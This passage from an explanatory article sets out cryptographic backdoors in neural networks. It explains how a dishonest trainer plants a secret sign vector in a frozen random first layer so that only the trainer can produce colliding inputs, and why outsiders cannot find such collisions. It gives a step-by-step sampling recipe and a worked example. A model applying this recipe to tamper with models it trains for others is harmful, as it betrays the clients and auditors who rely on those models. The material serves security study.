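# The computational advantage of a model's trainer over outsiders in finding adversarial inputs

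## What advantage can a model's trainer hold over everyone else?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden property that gives whoever knows a secret some power over the model that other people lack. Researchers have been planting backdoors in neural networks since at least 2017, mostly by trial and error, with experiments as their only evidence of how well the backdoors were hidden. In 2022 cryptographers began to apply their methods, which allow proofs about what an opponent can and cannot compute. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that leaves the model's everyday behaviour unchanged but lets the model's trainer produce certain pairs of inputs. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody else can find such pairs in any practical amount of time, even with a complete copy of the model.

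Most organisations that use a large model did not train it. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that they may hand the training to someone else because it takes expertise and a lot of computing power. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Lecture 16* of an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, use the example of a bank that sends its customer data to a startup and gets back a model for deciding on loans. The bank can run the model as often as it likes and read every number inside it, but the startup may still have an advantage over the bank.

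### Models and embeddings

A model here is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. For example, Fashion-MNIST is a public set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so a model receives it as a list of 784 whole numbers between 0 and 255. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple fixed rule to every entry of the result. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the outputs on a set of examples are good enough. Some designs keep part of the weights at their random starting values permanently, as in the first layer of the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study.

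The meaning of a model's output depends on its task. A classifier's output stands for a label, such as "ankle boot" or "approve the loan". An embedding is an output used for comparison. Training places the embeddings of similar inputs near each other, so software can judge how alike two inputs are by measuring the distance between their embeddings. For example, a face-recognition system can accept a new photograph if its embedding is close enough to that of a stored one. The distance is ordinary straight-line distance, extended from three coordinates to hundreds.

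### Two kinds of adversarial example, and the collision

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model go wrong. In the most studied kind, called *sensitivity-based*, a small change to the input that should not matter causes a large change in the output. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) gives a canonical example, in which a classifier mistakes a picture of a panda for a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to see.

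A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its output almost unchanged when the input changes a lot. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) gave an early definition of these *invariance-based* adversarial examples. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten "3" that becomes a "5" to any human reader when 20 pixels change, while an overly invariant model still classifies it as a "3". The paper also found that fixing one failure can worsen the other. One model had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no alteration within a set limit could change its output from the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues made alterations within that limit that were meant to change what the picture showed. The model agreed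 with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand, because its output stayed the same, as guaranteed, when the correct label had changed.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe the two failures as duals: nearby inputs with different outputs in one case, distant inputs with similar outputs in the other. Bogdanov and colleagues work with the second and put it in a form that suits proofs. Call the model M, and let x and x′ be two different inputs made of whole numbers. The pair is a *collision* if

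‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where the double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two outputs and δ is a small number. The smaller δ is, the stronger the collision.

This definition differs from the "3" and "5" case in two ways. It compares the outputs as lists of numbers, because a classifier with ten labels gives the same label to enormous numbers of unrelated pictures, and anyone can find two of them without a secret. It also doesn't depend on human judgment. Two inputs collide because their outputs are unusually close, whether the inputs look different or similar to a person, though their appearance partly determines how much harm the collision can do. In a small demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, Bogdanov and colleagues altered a picture of an ankle boot, and the embeddings of the original and altered pictures were much closer together than those of two separate ankle boots.

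### The trainer and the outsider

The *trainer* is the party that creates the model and controls the randomness used in training. That control is easy to overlook because nobody seems to choose random numbers. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists the random number generator among the pieces of code an attacker might modify. It adds that attackers can plant backdoors through the source code, particularly when a client outsources training to a more powerful entity.

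An *outsider* is anyone who has the full model, including its weights, but not the trainer's secret. Outsiders include the paying customer, an auditor the customer hires, and a thief who has copied the files.

Security researchers classify attackers by how much access they have to a model. With *black-box* access, a person can only submit inputs and read the outputs. With *white-box* access, the person can also read the weights. NIST also counts the training data as part of white-box knowledge, and uses "gray-box" for someone who knows the model and its parameters but not the data. Bogdanov and colleagues use "white-box" to mean access to the complete description of the model. Their outsider has this access, which makes their claim stronger than one about black-box access, since anyone who has the weights can compute every output. The outsider lacks only the *backdoor vector*, a list of +1s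 and −1s around which the trainer sampled the first layer.

### What it means for a search to be hard

The trainer's advantage is one of computing time. An outsider with unlimited time would be at no disadvantage, because they could try every possible backdoor vector. The vector has one entry for each input number, so for Fashion-MNIST pictures there are 2 to the power 784 candidates, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros.

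An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time stays below some fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³ for an input of size n. It may make random choices. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. Trying all 2ⁿ possibilities would take about 10³⁰ steps, or some forty thousand years at a billion billion steps per second. The definition is crude, since an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps counts as efficient but is useless in practice. Cryptographers accept it because changes in hardware or programming style don't affect which algorithms count as efficient.

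A probability is *negligible* if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1 divided by any fixed power of n. For example, a probability of 1/2ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n⁵ is not. This definition fits the one for efficiency because an efficient algorithm with a negligible chance of succeeding on each attempt still has only a negligible chance of succeeding after an efficient number of attempts.

The remaining term is *hard on average*. A problem is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on instances drawn at random, except with very small probability. Security requires this because some problems are hard only on a few contrived instances, and a secret that rested on such a problem would usually be easy to uncover. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) explains that all of cryptography depends on problems that are hard on average, and in particular on *one-way functions*,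 which are easy to compute and hard to invert on a random output. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and the paper describes whether their existence would follow even from the conjecture that P differs from NP as a long-standing open question. A cryptographer's claim that no efficient algorithm can do something therefore nearly always rests on an unproven assumption.

Factoring is a familiar example. Multiplying the primes 89 and 97 takes a few seconds on paper and gives 8,633. Someone given only 8,633 has to search for the two factors, which is quick for a number this small but becomes far harder as the primes get longer. A computer can still multiply two primes of many hundreds of digits instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical time. The difficulty also depends on how the number is chosen. Half of all whole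 numbers are even, so 2 is an obvious factor, and hard instances are therefore made by multiplying two large primes chosen at random.

The person who knows the factors of such a number never had to search for them, because they picked the primes first and built the public number from them. A trainer can likewise choose the secret vector before producing the public weights. The claim about models is more demanding, however, because a product of two primes has only one factorisation, whereas a model may contain a great many collisions and an outsider needs to find only one.

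### Why ordinary adversarial examples belong to everyone

The trainer has no such advantage with sensitivity-based examples like the panda and the gibbon, because anyone with the weights can find which way to push each pixel. They need only the *gradient*, which gives, for every entry of the input, the rate at which the model's error would grow if that entry moved slightly. Computing it takes little compute and uses the same routine as training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced the attack to a single step, which moves every entry by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error. A layer adds up hundreds or thousands of these shifts, so the total effect on the output grows with the number of inputs even though no single pixel changes much. On a test set of handwritten digits, one of the paper's networks misclassified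 89.4% of the images altered in this way. A similar network that was also trained on altered images misclassified 17.9%, which is still far from safe.

The recipe doesn't require knowing how the weights were trained, so a trainer and an outsider who follow it run the same computation on the same numbers. Nobody has found a way to repair models so that outsiders' attacks fail. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* (2025) estimates that there are about 9,000 papers on such attacks and reports no satisfactory long-term defence. Attackers may not even need the weights. Zhang and colleagues used a technique about ten years old to compute altered images on publicly available vision models, and the images also fooled commercial systems whose weights are secret. When outsiders can already fool a classifier, a hidden trigger that flips its label, of the kind cryptographers introduced in 2022,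 doesn't necessarily give the trigger's owner an advantage.

This approach works less well for finding collisions. Following a gradient means changing numbers by arbitrarily small amounts, but here both inputs must consist of whole numbers, and rounding a nearly perfect answer to whole numbers generally spoils it.

### The claims of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa

The theorem covers only networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a table of random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), with more inputs than outputs, and training must leave it unchanged. The later layers, taken together, must be *bi-Lipschitz*, meaning they neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than fixed factors. The inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range.

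Within them, a trainer who holds the backdoor vector can take any input and immediately produce a second one that collides with it. An efficient outsider who has every weight has only a negligible probability of finding even one pair whose outputs are comparably close. This limit on outsiders assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe. The gap between what the two can achieve grows exponentially with the compression ratio, the number of inputs to the first layer divided by the number of its outputs. The tampered model is also hard to tell from an honest one, even by examining its weights. A simple test does slightly better than guessing, but even a test with unlimited running time can do little better than that one, and its advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the compression ratio grows.

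## How does the trainer plant the secret vector?

The backdoor is entirely in the network's first layer, which is a matrix A, a table of numbers with m rows and n columns. Each output of the layer comes from one row a. The computer multiplies each entry of the input x by the matching entry of a and adds up the results, which is written a·x. Doing this for every row gives the layer's m outputs, written Ax. An honest trainer draws each entry of A independently from the standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A dishonest trainer wants a matrix that looks the same but makes Az almost zero, where z is the backdoor vector of +1s and −1s.

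A random table almost never has such small products with a vector picked in advance. The product of a random row with z is a sum of n independent Gaussian numbers, some with their signs flipped, so it is also Gaussian, with standard deviation √n. For the 784-pixel pictures of Fashion-MNIST, √n is 28. The trainer needs every row's product with z to lie between −κ√n and κ√n, where κ (kappa) is a small number that measures the quality of the vector. Bogdanov and colleagues set κ at roughly 2 to the power −n/m, so it halves every time the compression ratio n/m rises by one. The trainer could just as easily make the products exactly zero. But an untampered random table is very unlikely to have a vector of +1s and −1s whose products are far below that level, so a much smaller κ would let anyone with unlimited time to check every candidate detect the tampering.

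### Secret first, matrix second

Someone who receives a finished matrix and wants a good z for it must satisfy m requirements with one list of signs. Flipping one sign changes all m products, so a flip that improves one row will often make others worse. The trainer avoids this search by choosing z before the matrix exists. The trainer can then adjust the n numbers in each row to meet that row's single requirement, without affecting the other rows.

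Computer scientists call this kind of trick *planting*. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Krzakala and Zdeborová, 2009) describes it as the standard way to generate hard puzzles that are guaranteed to have a solution. The puzzle-setter picks the solution first and then adds only constraints that agree with it. The paper's main example is graph colouring, which means colouring a set of points so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding such a colouring for a given set of links can be very hard. A puzzle-setter who colours the points at random, and then links only points of different colours, already has a solution. Krzakala and Zdeborová note that hard puzzles with a known solution also interest cryptographers as a source of one-way functions.

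The trainer has an advantage because they choose the secret vector before drawing the random matrix. If somebody else had drawn the matrix, the trainer would face the same search as an outsider.

### The sampling procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw z by tossing a fair coin for each of its n entries, +1 for heads and −1 for tails.
2. For each row, draw a small target b from the Gaussian distribution with standard deviation √n, restricted to the range from −κ√n to κ√n.
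3. Draw the row a from the standard Gaussian distribution in n dimensions, conditioned on a·z being equal to b.
4. Stack the m rows to form A, and keep z.

Every row gets its own target, but all rows share the same z. The trainer can throw away the targets afterwards. For Fashion-MNIST, the secret is 784 signs, which fit into 98 bytes.

The trainer could get the same result more simply by drawing an ordinary Gaussian row, keeping it if its product with z falls in the allowed range, and otherwise discarding it and trying again. Bogdanov and colleagues use this procedure, called *rejection sampling*, to introduce the idea, but it can take too long. A row passes with probability about 0.8κ. Suppose κ is exactly 2 to the power −n/m, where n is the number of inputs and m is the number of outputs. With 784 inputs and 256 outputs, about one row in ten passes, so the method is practical. With 10,000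 inputs and 100 outputs, κ is 2 to the power −100, and the trainer would have to draw more than 10³⁰ candidates for each row, on average. Rejection sampling stops being efficient once κ shrinks faster than every fixed power of 1/n, and the strongest backdoors need κ to be that small.

Steps 2 and 3 avoid the waiting. For any fixed z, the product of an honest row with z has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation √n. Rejection sampling keeps only the part of that distribution inside the allowed range, so the trainer can draw b directly from that part and then look for a row whose product with z equals b. When κ is small, the range is so narrow that the distribution is almost flat across it, and b is close to uniformly random.

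Step 3 is easy because of the symmetry of the Gaussian distribution. In n dimensions it looks the same from every direction, so the component of a random row along z is independent of its components at right angles to z. The trainer can fix the component along z and leave the others as they fell. In practice this means drawing an ordinary Gaussian row r and sliding it along the direction of z until the product is right:

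a = r − ((r·z − b)/n) z.

Cong, Chen and Zhou (2016), in *Fast Simulation of Hyperplane-Truncated Multivariate Normal Distributions*, proved that a more general version of this correction gives exactly the conditional distribution. In their two-dimensional example, the coordinates must add up to 1, and the correction moves the point (1, 2) to (0, 1). Their method handles several constraints by solving a small system of equations. The trainer has only one constraint per row, so solving the system reduces to dividing by n. *Efficient sampling from a multivariate normal distribution* (2025) describes an equivalent procedure as very fast. For the matrix with 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the trainer needs a few arithmetic operations for each of the million entries, instead of 10³⁰ attempts per row.

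The correction is also small. Since r·z is typically about √n in size, each entry of the row moves by about 1/√n, which is 0.036 when n is 784, while the entries have a standard deviation of 1. The finished matrix is therefore close to an honestly generated one, though its distribution is not exactly the same.

### One row by hand

A row with four entries is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the secret be

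z = (1, −1, −1, 1),

and suppose the trainer's ordinary Gaussian draw is

r = (0.9, −0.3, 1.1, 0.4).

Then r·z = 0.9 + 0.3 − 1.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. If the target b is 0.02, the product is too large by 0.48. Subtracting z once from the row lowers the product by z·z, which is 4, so the trainer has to subtract 0.48/4 = 0.12 times z. The result is

a = (0.78, −0.18, 1.22, 0.28),

and a·z = 0.78 + 0.18 − 1.22 + 0.28 = 0.02, as required.

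Take any input, for example x = (3, 5, 2, 7). Its output is 2.34 − 0.90 + 2.44 + 1.96 = 5.84. Its partner x + z is (4, 4, 1, 8), whose output is 3.12 − 0.72 + 1.22 + 2.24 = 5.86. The outputs differ by only 0.02, even though all four entries changed by 1. Raising just the first entry by 1 would raise the output by 0.78. With the uncorrected row r, the two outputs would have been 6.2 and 6.7.

This example is not secure, because an outsider who reads the row can try all 16 sign patterns in a minute or two. They would find that z and −z give products of 0.02 and −0.02, while every other pattern gives a product of at least 0.34 in absolute value. But the number of patterns doubles with each extra input, while the trainer's work grows only in proportion to the number of entries in the matrix.

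### From the matrix to the network

The rest of the network takes the m outputs of the first layer and processes them further. If g stands for all the later layers together, the network is

F(x) = g(Ax).

In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, honest and dishonest trainers differ only in how they draw A. Both then give A to the same training routine, which fits g to the data. The dishonest trainer doesn't have to tamper with the training data or the later layers, and the routine doesn't need z as an input.

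To use the backdoor on an input x, the trainer adds z to it. The first layer only multiplies and adds, so

A(x + z) = Ax + Az.

The two outputs of the first layer differ by Az for every input x, so one secret is certain to work on every input, whereas many attacks succeed only with high probability. Each of the m entries of Az has absolute value at most κ√n, so the length of Az is at most κ√(mn).

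The later layers can stretch this difference. In the example, suppose that they multiply the single output by 3. The outputs 5.84 and 5.86 become 17.52 and 17.58, and the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.06. In general, if the later layers never stretch a distance by more than a factor β, then

‖F(x + z) − F(x)‖ ≤ βκ√(mn).

The right-hand side is the trainer's collision distance. With κ at its usual setting, it is β√(mn)/2^(n/m), up to a constant factor. The square root grows slowly, so the power of 2 dominates once the first layer compresses strongly. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, Az would have a length of about 1,000 in an honest matrix for a z chosen in advance. In the planted matrix, its length is below 10⁻²⁷, again up to a constant. The 32-bit numbers common in computing hold about seven significant digits, far too few for a difference this small. In the proof, the trainer may store each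 weight with more digits, as long as the number of digits stays below some fixed power of n.

The paper's general theorem omits a factor of √n from the trainer's distance. This appears to be a slip, since the stated distance doesn't follow from the paper's own bound on Az. It doesn't affect the claimed advantage, because the theorem's distance for outsiders is too conservative by the same factor, so the ratio of the two is correct.

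### What the theorem requires of the first layer

The theorem has to show that the trainer can find collisions and that outsiders can't find their own. The first part requires much less than the full theorem, and the theorem's three conditions on the network matter to different degrees for the two parts.

The trainer's collisions and the hardness for outsiders both depend on the first layer staying frozen. If training changed the matrix A, the product of the change with z would be added to Az, which would normally no longer be small. The matrix would also no longer be Gaussian, and the hardness assumption covers only Gaussian matrices. The trainer's collisions would work with any matrix that makes Az small, Gaussian or not. Compression allows κ to be so small without making the matrix noticeably different from a Gaussian one.

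Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an untrained first layer is common in *random feature learning*, where trained layers work on the outputs of a fixed random one. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, helps to explain why a random layer can be useful. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Gaussian matrix with enough rows approximately preserves the lengths of all the vectors in a finite set, up to a common scaling. The number of rows needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the set. If the vectors are the differences between pictures, similar pictures stay close together and dissimilar ones stay apart.

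The lemma requires that the set of vectors not depend on the matrix. Pictures of clothing meet this condition because nobody chose them with the matrix in mind. But the trainer sampled the matrix based on the backdoor vector z, so the lemma doesn't cover z. The first layer can therefore treat ordinary data normally and still shrink z almost to nothing.

### Why the inputs must be bounded whole numbers

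This condition is needed only to make the problem hard for outsiders. The equation A(x + z) = Ax + Az holds for any list of numbers, so the trainer could still use the secret vector if inputs could be fractions. But with real-valued inputs, anyone could solve for a vector that A sends exactly to zero. The inputs must be whole numbers of limited size, as Bogdanov and colleagues noted in 2025, because without the limit outsiders could scale such a vector up until all its entries were whole numbers.

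The condition fits digital images well, since their pixel values are already whole numbers from 0 to 255. However, adding z can turn a black pixel into −1 or a white one into 256, which the file format doesn't allow. The formal definition permits this, as it only requires that the partner's largest entry, ignoring signs, exceed the original's by no more than 1. In their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues made all the pictures greyer after training to leave room at both ends of the range, and the accuracy of a simple classifier working from the network's embeddings fell from about 89% to about 86.5%.

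### Why the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much

In symbols, the bi-Lipschitz condition on the later layers requires two positive numbers, α and β, such that for any two outputs u and v of the first layer

α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖.

The trainer's collisions need only the upper bound, β, which limits how far the later layers can pull the two outputs apart. If the later layers shrank distances drastically, the collisions would become stronger.

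The impossibility result relies on the lower bound. Suppose an outsider finds two different inputs x₁ and x₂ whose final outputs are within δ of each other. By the lower bound, their first-layer outputs are within δ/α, so x₁ − x₂ is a nonzero vector of bounded whole numbers whose product with A is tiny. Cryptographic assumptions imply that finding such a vector is hard for a random Gaussian matrix. The planted matrix isn't quite a random Gaussian one, but the two distributions are close enough that an efficient method with a non-negligible chance of success on planted matrices would also have a non-negligible chance on random Gaussian ones.

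Without a lower bound, outsiders might avoid the hard problem by finding collisions in the later layers. For example, those layers might use the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), a common component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with 0. Because A has more columns than rows, an outsider can use ordinary linear algebra to find an input for which all the first-layer outputs are well below zero. Rounding the input to whole numbers changes the outputs a little but leaves them negative, so a ReLU turns them all into zeros. Two different inputs of this kind have identical outputs from there on, which gives the outsider a perfect collision without the secret.

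Bogdanov and colleagues therefore use the *leaky* ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant, so different inputs always give different outputs. They also require the weight matrices of the later layers to be *well-conditioned*, meaning that the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector is not much greater than the smallest. This rules out later layers with fewer outputs than inputs, since such a layer sends some nonzero vectors to zero. A classifier with ten labels would probably need such a layer to produce only ten outputs, which is one reason the demonstration uses an embedding model. The embedding model's first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and no later layer reduces that number.

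A penalty during training pushes the columns of the later matrices towards being perpendicular to one another and of length 1, to keep the matrices well-conditioned. The network still learned something useful under these restrictions. The simple classifier reached 89% accuracy, while purely linear models reached at most 84% on the same pictures.

A leaky ReLU never stretches a distance, so it never weakens the trainer's collisions. But it can shrink a distance by a factor of 100 at the usual slope of 0.01 for negative inputs. The bounds multiply from layer to layer, so in a network with three leaky ReLUs, the guaranteed lower bound falls by a factor of up to a million, and the theorem's limit on what outsiders can find weakens by the same factor.

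## Why do colliding inputs exist that no efficient search finds?

For an outsider, finding a collision means finding a nonzero vector x of whole numbers, the difference between the two inputs, for which every entry of Ax is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the entries of x can run from −255 to 255. One such vector gives many collisions, because it can be added to any input whose pixel values would stay within range.

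Researchers in statistics and computer science studied this search before anyone used it for backdoors. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) defines the *symmetric binary perceptron problem*: given a random Gaussian matrix A with m rows and n columns, find a list x of n signs, each +1 or −1, such that every entry of Ax lies between −κ√n and κ√n. A perceptron is an early, simple neural network that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The problem is called symmetric because the two bounds are equally far from zero, whereas the asymmetric version only requires every entry of Ax to be above a threshold. An outsider looking for collisions has a slightly easier task, since x may also contain zeros and larger whole numbers.

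If the matrix has only one row, the task is the *number partitioning problem*. The row is a list of n numbers, and the signs divide them into two groups whose sums should be as nearly equal as possible. For arbitrary lists, this was one of the six original NP-complete problems in Garey and Johnson's textbook, but that doesn't show that the problem is hard for random lists, as backdoors require.

### Counting the solutions

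A short calculation shows how small κ can be before solutions run out. For a fixed list of signs, the product with one random row lands within κ√n of zero with probability q, the chance that a standard Gaussian number lies within κ of zero. As in rejection sampling, q is about 0.8κ when κ is small. The rows are independent, so all m products are small enough with probability qᵐ. There are 2ⁿ lists of signs, and Bogdanov and colleagues multiply the two:

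expected number of solutions = 2ⁿ · qᵐ.

For example, with n = 20 and m = 2 there are about a million lists. At κ = 0.01, each succeeds with probability 0.000064, so a random matrix has 67 solutions on average. At κ = 0.001, the average is 0.7. In general, the average reaches 1 when q = 2^(−n/m), so solutions should exist down to a κ of about that size.

A high average number of solutions doesn't guarantee that a typical matrix has any. If one matrix in a million had a billion solutions and the others had none, the average would still be a thousand. Three papers published between 2019 and 2021, which Vafa and Vaikuntanathan summarise, ruled this out for the symmetric perceptron. They showed that a typical matrix has solutions down to the level expected from the average, and none much below it.

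With n = 1,000 inputs and m = 100 outputs, solutions exist down to a κ of about 0.001. At that level, some list of signs brings all 100 products within a few hundredths of zero, while a random list gives products of around 32. The best guarantee for an efficient algorithm is a κ of roughly √(m/n), or 0.32, ignoring constant factors. At κ = 0.01, which lies between these two levels, the formula gives about 10⁹¹ solutions, but they make up only one in 10²¹⁰ of all lists, so random guessing won't find any.

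The gap widens quickly as the compression ratio grows. With 2,000 inputs and the same 100 outputs, solutions exist for κ down to about one millionth, while √(m/n) falls only to 0.22. Adding 100 inputs halves the smallest κ for which solutions exist, but halving the κ that the algorithm reaches requires four times as many inputs.

### Rounding an exact solution

If x could contain fractions, the outsider could use ordinary linear algebra. The four-entry row from the earlier example, (0.78, −0.18, 1.22, 0.28), has a product of exactly zero with (1.22, 0, −0.78, 0). Rounding that vector to whole numbers gives (1, 0, −1, 0), whose product is −0.44, compared with 0.02 for the backdoor vector. Multiplying by 100 instead of rounding gives (122, 0, −78, 0), which keeps the product at exactly zero. But weights with more than two decimal places would generally need larger whole numbers, which soon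 exceed the limit on the inputs.

Bogdanov and colleagues analysed this method, which they call kernel rounding, in their 2025 paper on random matrices. They showed that the rounding error behaves like a vector independent of the matrix. Rounding changes each entry by up to 1/2, so the rounded vector's product with each row is Gaussian with a standard deviation of up to √n/2, or about 16 when n is 1,000. (A few entries may change more because the algorithm has to cut them off at the size limit.) The rounded vector is no longer an exact solution, and the guarantee doesn't improve as the compression ratio grows.

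### Adding or subtracting one column at a time

The figure of √(m/n) comes from work by Nikhil Bansal and Joel Spencer. They studied *online* algorithms, which receive the columns of the matrix one by one and must choose each entry of x before seeing the next column. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple version for Gaussian matrices. It keeps a running total y, a vector of m numbers that starts at zero. For each new column, it either adds the column to y or subtracts it, whichever leaves y shorter, and records the choice as the next sign in x. After the last column, y equals Ax.

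The algorithm stops improving because its one choice per column, the sign, controls only one direction, while the column changes y in all the others. Each column has a part along y and a part at right angles to it. The algorithm can always choose the sign so that the part along y shortens y, by about 0.8 on average. The part at right angles has a length of about √m and lengthens y whichever sign the algorithm chooses. By Pythagoras's theorem, it adds about m/(2L) when y has length L. The two effects cancel when L is about 0.63m, and y then stays near that length however many columns follow.

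For 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the algorithm ends with a y of length about 63, compared with about 316 for a random list of signs. But the best list of signs gives a length below one half.

Bansal and Spencer's proof covers matrices whose entries are all +1 or −1, and it limits the largest entry of Ax. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan report that the same guarantee is still a conjecture for Gaussian matrices. The proof for the version above applies to Gaussian matrices, but it limits the length of Ax, not its largest entry. Algorithms that examine the whole matrix at once could in principle do much better than online ones, but nobody has found an efficient one that does.

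### Allowing larger whole numbers

An outsider can also use numbers larger than 1. Bogdanov and colleagues studied lists x whose entries are whole numbers between −B and B. Their κ compares the length of Ax with the length that a fixed x of the same length would typically give. For lists of signs, this is close to the earlier definition.

Their online algorithm starts by adding or subtracting B times each column. The running total settles at a length proportional to Bm, B times too long, but x becomes long as well. Towards the end, the algorithm repeatedly halves the multiplier until it reaches 1, keeping each value for enough columns to let the total shrink to its new level. The final total has a length of order m, as before, while x is about B times longer than a list of signs, so the relative κ is about √(m/n)/B. When there are too few columns for all the halvings, kernel rounding can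 be used instead, but it loses a logarithmic factor.

Solutions exist at far smaller values, down to about (2B + 1) to the power −n/m. With B = 255 and ten inputs per output, the smallest is about 10⁻²⁷, while the algorithm's formula gives 0.001. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that no efficient algorithm can do better than √(m/n)/B, up to logarithmic factors.

However, larger numbers only move the inputs further apart in this algorithm, without bringing the outputs any closer together. The backdoor paper defines a collision by the distance between the outputs alone, so an outsider who uses this algorithm gains nothing from the extra range. Bogdanov and colleagues note in that paper that a relative definition would change the backdoor's strength by a factor of at most about B√n. That factor is about 8,000 for 1,000 pixels with B = 255, so the choice of definition makes little difference only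 when the compression ratio is high.

### A single row

With one row, the best known efficient algorithm is the differencing method that Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp published in 1982. It sorts the numbers, replaces the two largest with their difference, and repeats until one number is left. Each replacement puts the two numbers in opposite groups without yet deciding which goes where.

Given the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, the method replaces 8 and 7 with their difference, 1, which leaves 6, 5, 4, 1. It then replaces 6 and 5 with 1, which leaves 4, 1, 1. The next step leaves 3, 1, and the last leaves 2. Working backwards gives the groups {8, 6} and {7, 5, 4}, with sums of 14 and 16. But a perfect split exists, since {8, 7} and {6, 5, 4} both sum to 15. The method missed it because its first step put 8 and 7 in opposite groups, and it never revises a step.

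The method does much better on long random lists than this example suggests. Neighbouring numbers in a long sorted list are close together, so their differences are tiny, and the differences between those differences are smaller still. Each round of pairing roughly halves the list, so there are about log₂ n rounds. The final κ is about 2^(−(log₂ n)²), up to a constant factor in the exponent. For n = 1,000, (log₂ n)² is about 100, but splits exist with κ as small as about 2^(−1,000), so the algorithm still finishes far from the best split.

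### What the overlap gap rules out

Failing to find a better algorithm is weak evidence that none exists. Researchers have therefore looked for features of the set of solutions that would obstruct whole families of algorithms. The main one is the *overlap gap property*. The overlap of two lists of signs is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they agree in half their positions, and 0.5 if they agree in three quarters.

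Bogdanov and colleagues proved a version of the property for groups of solutions. When κ is somewhat below √(m/n)/B, there is a group size r and a narrow range of overlaps, close to but below 1, such that a typical matrix has no r solutions whose pairwise overlaps all fall in that range. Using the same kind of counting as before, they multiplied the number of groups with overlaps in that range by the probability that all r members are solutions, and the product was close to zero. Their result extends earlier work by Gamarnik, Kızıldağ, Perkins and Xu on lists of signs.

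This is an obstacle for *stable* algorithms, whose output changes only a little when the input changes a little. Suppose an online algorithm runs on r matrices that share their first t columns and have independent random columns after that. If t equals n, the matrices are identical, so the outputs are too, and every overlap is 1. If t is 0, the outputs are unrelated. Lowering t by one column at a time changes the overlaps in small steps, so at some point they must all enter the forbidden range. The counting argument also covers matrices related in this way, so the r outputs can't all be solutions there, and the algorithm must fail on at least one of the matrices.

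The theorem has limits even for online algorithms. It assumes that the length of the output is nearly the same from one random matrix to another, which is true of the algorithms described above. It also rules out only algorithms with a failure rate well below 1/n. It doesn't rule out an algorithm that works on half of all matrices, which would be enough for many outsiders.

More importantly, the argument doesn't apply to unstable algorithms, whose entire output may change when one number in the matrix changes. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that a problem may be easy even when its solutions have this structure. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open whether lattice algorithms could improve on the best known methods for these problems.

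If certain lattice problems are hard, their own hardness result rules out every efficient algorithm, stable or not, including those that succeed only occasionally. The table compares the results by their values of κ for x with entries no larger than 1, leaving out constant factors. Here ε is any small positive constant, and c is a fixed one.

| | One row (m = 1) | Many rows | Many rows, with n = 1,000 and m = 100 |
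|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions exist down to | 2^(−n) | 2^(−n/m) | 0.001 |
| Best efficient algorithm reaches | 2^(−c(log n)²) | √(m/n) | 0.32 |
| Overlap gap begins below | 2^(−√(n log n)) | √(m/n) / √(log(n/m)) | 0.2 |
| Hard for all efficient algorithms, if lattice problems are hard | 2^(−(log n)^(3+ε)) | 1/(√n · m^ε) | 0.03 |

With many rows, the level the algorithm reaches and the level the hardness result covers differ by a factor of about √m, which is 10 in this example. No theorem excludes an efficient, unstable algorithm that reaches 0.1. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan nearly eliminate this difference when the number of inputs is a large power of the number of outputs, but their proof does not cover a layer whose inputs and outputs grow in proportion. If a layer keeps ten inputs per output as it grows, the level in the last row eventually falls below the point where solutions exist. The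 hardness result then gives no information, and the overlap gap is the main remaining evidence of hardness.

The result for one row is also informative only for very long lists. For n = 1,000, (log₂ n)³ is about 990, so hardness would begin almost exactly where solutions run out. For n = 1,000,000, it would begin at around 2^−8,000, while solutions exist down to 2^−1,000,000.

### Collisions in honest models

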